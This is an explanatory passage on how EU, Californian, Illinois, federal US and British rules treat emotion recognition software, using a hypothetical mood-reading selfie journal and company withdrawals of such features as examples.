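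The lawmakers acknowledged the scientific dispute in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reports that the recital mentions "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of the technology. The European Commission's draft guidelines list three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability. These match all of Barrett and colleagues' four conditions but validity.

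Besides scientific concerns, *Recital 44* bases the ban on the imbalance of power at work and in education, and on the risk that these systems will lead to unfavorable treatment. Employees and students can't easily refuse them. Even a system that read feelings perfectly would be illegal in most workplaces, and some people would find it more intrusive than an inaccurate one.

### Detecting a smile or inferring happiness

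The EU AI Act doesn't count "the mere detection of readily apparent expressions", such as a smile or a frown, as emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion. The European Commission gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its news presenters smile at the camera. The office doors in Beijing that open when someone smiles probably wouldn't count as emotion recognition either.

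The definition roughly separates describing what a face did from describing what the person felt. An app that only reports "Your brows are lowered" falls outside the definition, but it falls within it if it turns lowered brows into a mood score, even with the same camera and measurements.

It is less clear whether the rules cover software that claims only that a face *looks* angry. The European Commission counts systems meant to detect that a person is "showing" an angry attitude as emotion recognition, so that developers can't avoid the rules by talking about attitudes. A disclaimer like Amazon's, that a label doesn't determine the person's internal state, may therefore not exempt a product. FaceValue, the program that draws a popping vein beside an angry-looking face in a video meeting, would be a borderline case. If it counts as emotion recognition, employers in the EU couldn't give it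 to their staff for ordinary meetings.

The broadcaster's example also leaves a gap, because a manager could look at the smile counts and decide that a presenter is unhappy. The presenter would be no better off than if the software had made that inference.

### The same journal from three suppliers

If Mara downloads a selfie journal for herself, the ban doesn't apply, and she has no duties under the Act because it excludes personal, non-professional use. That exclusion doesn't cover the developer, and a journal that infers moods from faces would very likely be high-risk. The closest example in the draft guidelines is a smartwatch that monitors its owner's mood and suggests improvements, which the European Commission classifies as high-risk even if only the owner sees the results.

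Some systems in high-risk areas can avoid being classified as high-risk if they only do minor or preparatory tasks, but systems that profile people can't use this exemption. Evaluating someone's mood every morning probably counts as profiling. The guidelines are still a draft and aren't binding. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

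The developer may also avoid the high-risk requirements by releasing the journal early. Under the amended timetable, a system already on the market before December 2, 2027 has to meet them only if its design changes significantly after that date, so a journal released in 2026 and changed little afterward might never have to. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

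The duty to inform fits this case poorly. It binds the "deployer", which McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* describes as the downstream operator rather than the developer. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists a wearable that infers mood among the systems covered. But if the software runs on Mara's own phone, she may be its only operator, and she already knows what it does. The notice also doesn't have to explain the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, let alone how often it is wrong.

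If Mara's employer supplies the journal and asks her to use it at work, the ban very probably applies. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* quotes the text of the ban, which has no exception for employees who agree or for results that the employer never sees. Presenting the journal as a wellness benefit doesn't qualify it for the medical exception, because the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) don't extend that exception to general monitoring of stress or well-being. An employer who only pays for a subscription that people use privately at home has a better argument that the ban doesn't apply, since that use may not be "in the areas of workplace". The safest choice would be a journal in which people report how they feel, with no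 inference from their faces, although data protection law would still apply to their answers.

A school that requires its students to use the journal breaks the same ban. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, an online language course may use emotion detection, but the European Commission treats such an app as prohibited if an educational institution requires students to use it. A tool for treating a particular student could qualify for the medical exception, but it would then count as high-risk, and the school would have to tell the student that it was operating.

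### American rules

The United States has no federal law specifically about emotion recognition. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, which could include an unsupported claim that a product can identify people's emotions. Otherwise, the rules depend on the state and on what the product is for.

California has the most direct law, Assembly Bill 1883. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance of employees* (2026). The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces, prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state" or for collecting data from the nervous system. Each violation can cost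 up to $500.

California's ban is broader than the EU's in one respect, because it also applies to tools that don't use biometric data. It could cover software that infers employees' moods from their emails. It is narrower in other respects, because it protects employees but not students or customers, and it exempts some aerospace and defense work where federal law or a federal contract makes the tool reasonably necessary.

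The law has no medical exception, and its treatment of safety is unclear. It expressly does not prohibit employers from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) summarizes an April draft that allowed this only if the tool made no inferences about emotions. The final version doesn't spell out that condition. Barnes & Thornburg still read it as allowing only safety tools that avoid the prohibited uses, but an employer could argue otherwise.

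A journal supplied by an employer could count as a surveillance tool, since the definition includes any system that collects employee data by any means other than a person's direct observation. If the data never left the employee's phone, a court would have to decide whether the employer was using the tool "on" anyone.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 instead requires companies to get a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and it lets people sue for $1,000 or more if companies don't. The statute excludes photographs, so a selfie isn't a biometric identifier, but measurements that software extracts from it may be. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law covers only data that can identify a person. A journaling app that records only how far the lip corners have moved might therefore fall outside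 it. Even when the law applies, it gives people control over their data but doesn't require emotion labels to be accurate. A separate Illinois law requires employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews.

Whether software is a wellness product or a medical device depends on what its developer claims, so rewriting an app store listing could change how the same program is classified. Federal law excludes software from the definition of a device if it is for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease. A journaling app that promises to help people notice their moods can usually qualify as a wellness product. One that promises to detect depression, as the MoodCapture researchers hope to do, makes a diagnostic claim and would normally be a medical device.

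In the United States, this gives developers a reason to make vague claims. The EU's workplace ban has nearly the opposite effect, because it can allow a system with a genuine medical purpose but not a wellness product.

### Companies and regulators that cited the science

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the features of its Face service that were meant to infer emotional states. Natasha Crampton, who led the company's responsible AI work, cited the lack of scientific consensus on how to define emotions and doubts about whether the inferences held across regions and groups of people. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had until June 2023. Microsoft also withdrew several other features, including smile detection, going further than the EU's definition would have required. It kept the technology for limited accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, an app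 that describes people and objects to blind users.

Not all other companies have followed. Amazon's Rekognition still returns emotion labels. HireVue, which sells software for job interviews, had already announced in 2021 that it was dropping facial analysis, but mainly because applicants' faces added little information beyond their words.

In October 2022, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued a warning about emotion analysis technologies. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said that they "may not work yet, or indeed ever" and that the office had yet to see one that satisfied data protection law. The office has since published guidance on biometric data, which deals mainly with identifying people. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's workplace ban, so a company there has to show that its use of emotion analysis complies with general data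 protection and equality law.

### Whether the bans reach the right tools

Business groups opposed an early version of California's bill because it would have blocked uses they considered legitimate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes their examples, which include tools that detect shouting, calls for help or unsafe driving. Oakland Privacy, which supported the bill, replied that employers could do all of this just as well by other means. Lawmakers later removed the restrictions on facial and gait recognition, which answered part of the objection. Detecting a shout also doesn't require inferring whether the person is angry or afraid.

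The objection is stronger for tools meant to help the person being analyzed, such as MindMirror or a tutoring program that responds to students' faces. An employer or college in the EU that adopted such a tool would probably break the ban, even if it never saw the results. The AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so scientists can still study these tools, but they may have less reason to if nobody can apply their findings at work or in class.

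Other critics think the bans are too narrow. The privacy group EPIC (2024) told the Dutch data protection regulator that emotion recognition "should be banned in all contexts". The exceptions for medical and safety uses support its case. These purposes may justify more intrusion, but they don't make a scowl better evidence of anger. Software used to spot angry drivers will raise the same false alarms about people squinting into the sun as it would in a wellness program. The bans also don't cover pain detection, because the Act treats pain as a physical state, although viewers in the research described earlier couldn't reliably tell real pain from faked pain.

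Police use is the hardest exception to reconcile with the stated doubts. The European Commission lists body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" from someone's face, gait and movements as high-risk, so they aren't necessarily prohibited. A wrong label could affect how an armed officer treats a stranger. Article 50(3) also waives the duty to inform people about systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crimes, so the stranger may never learn that software labelled them aggressive.
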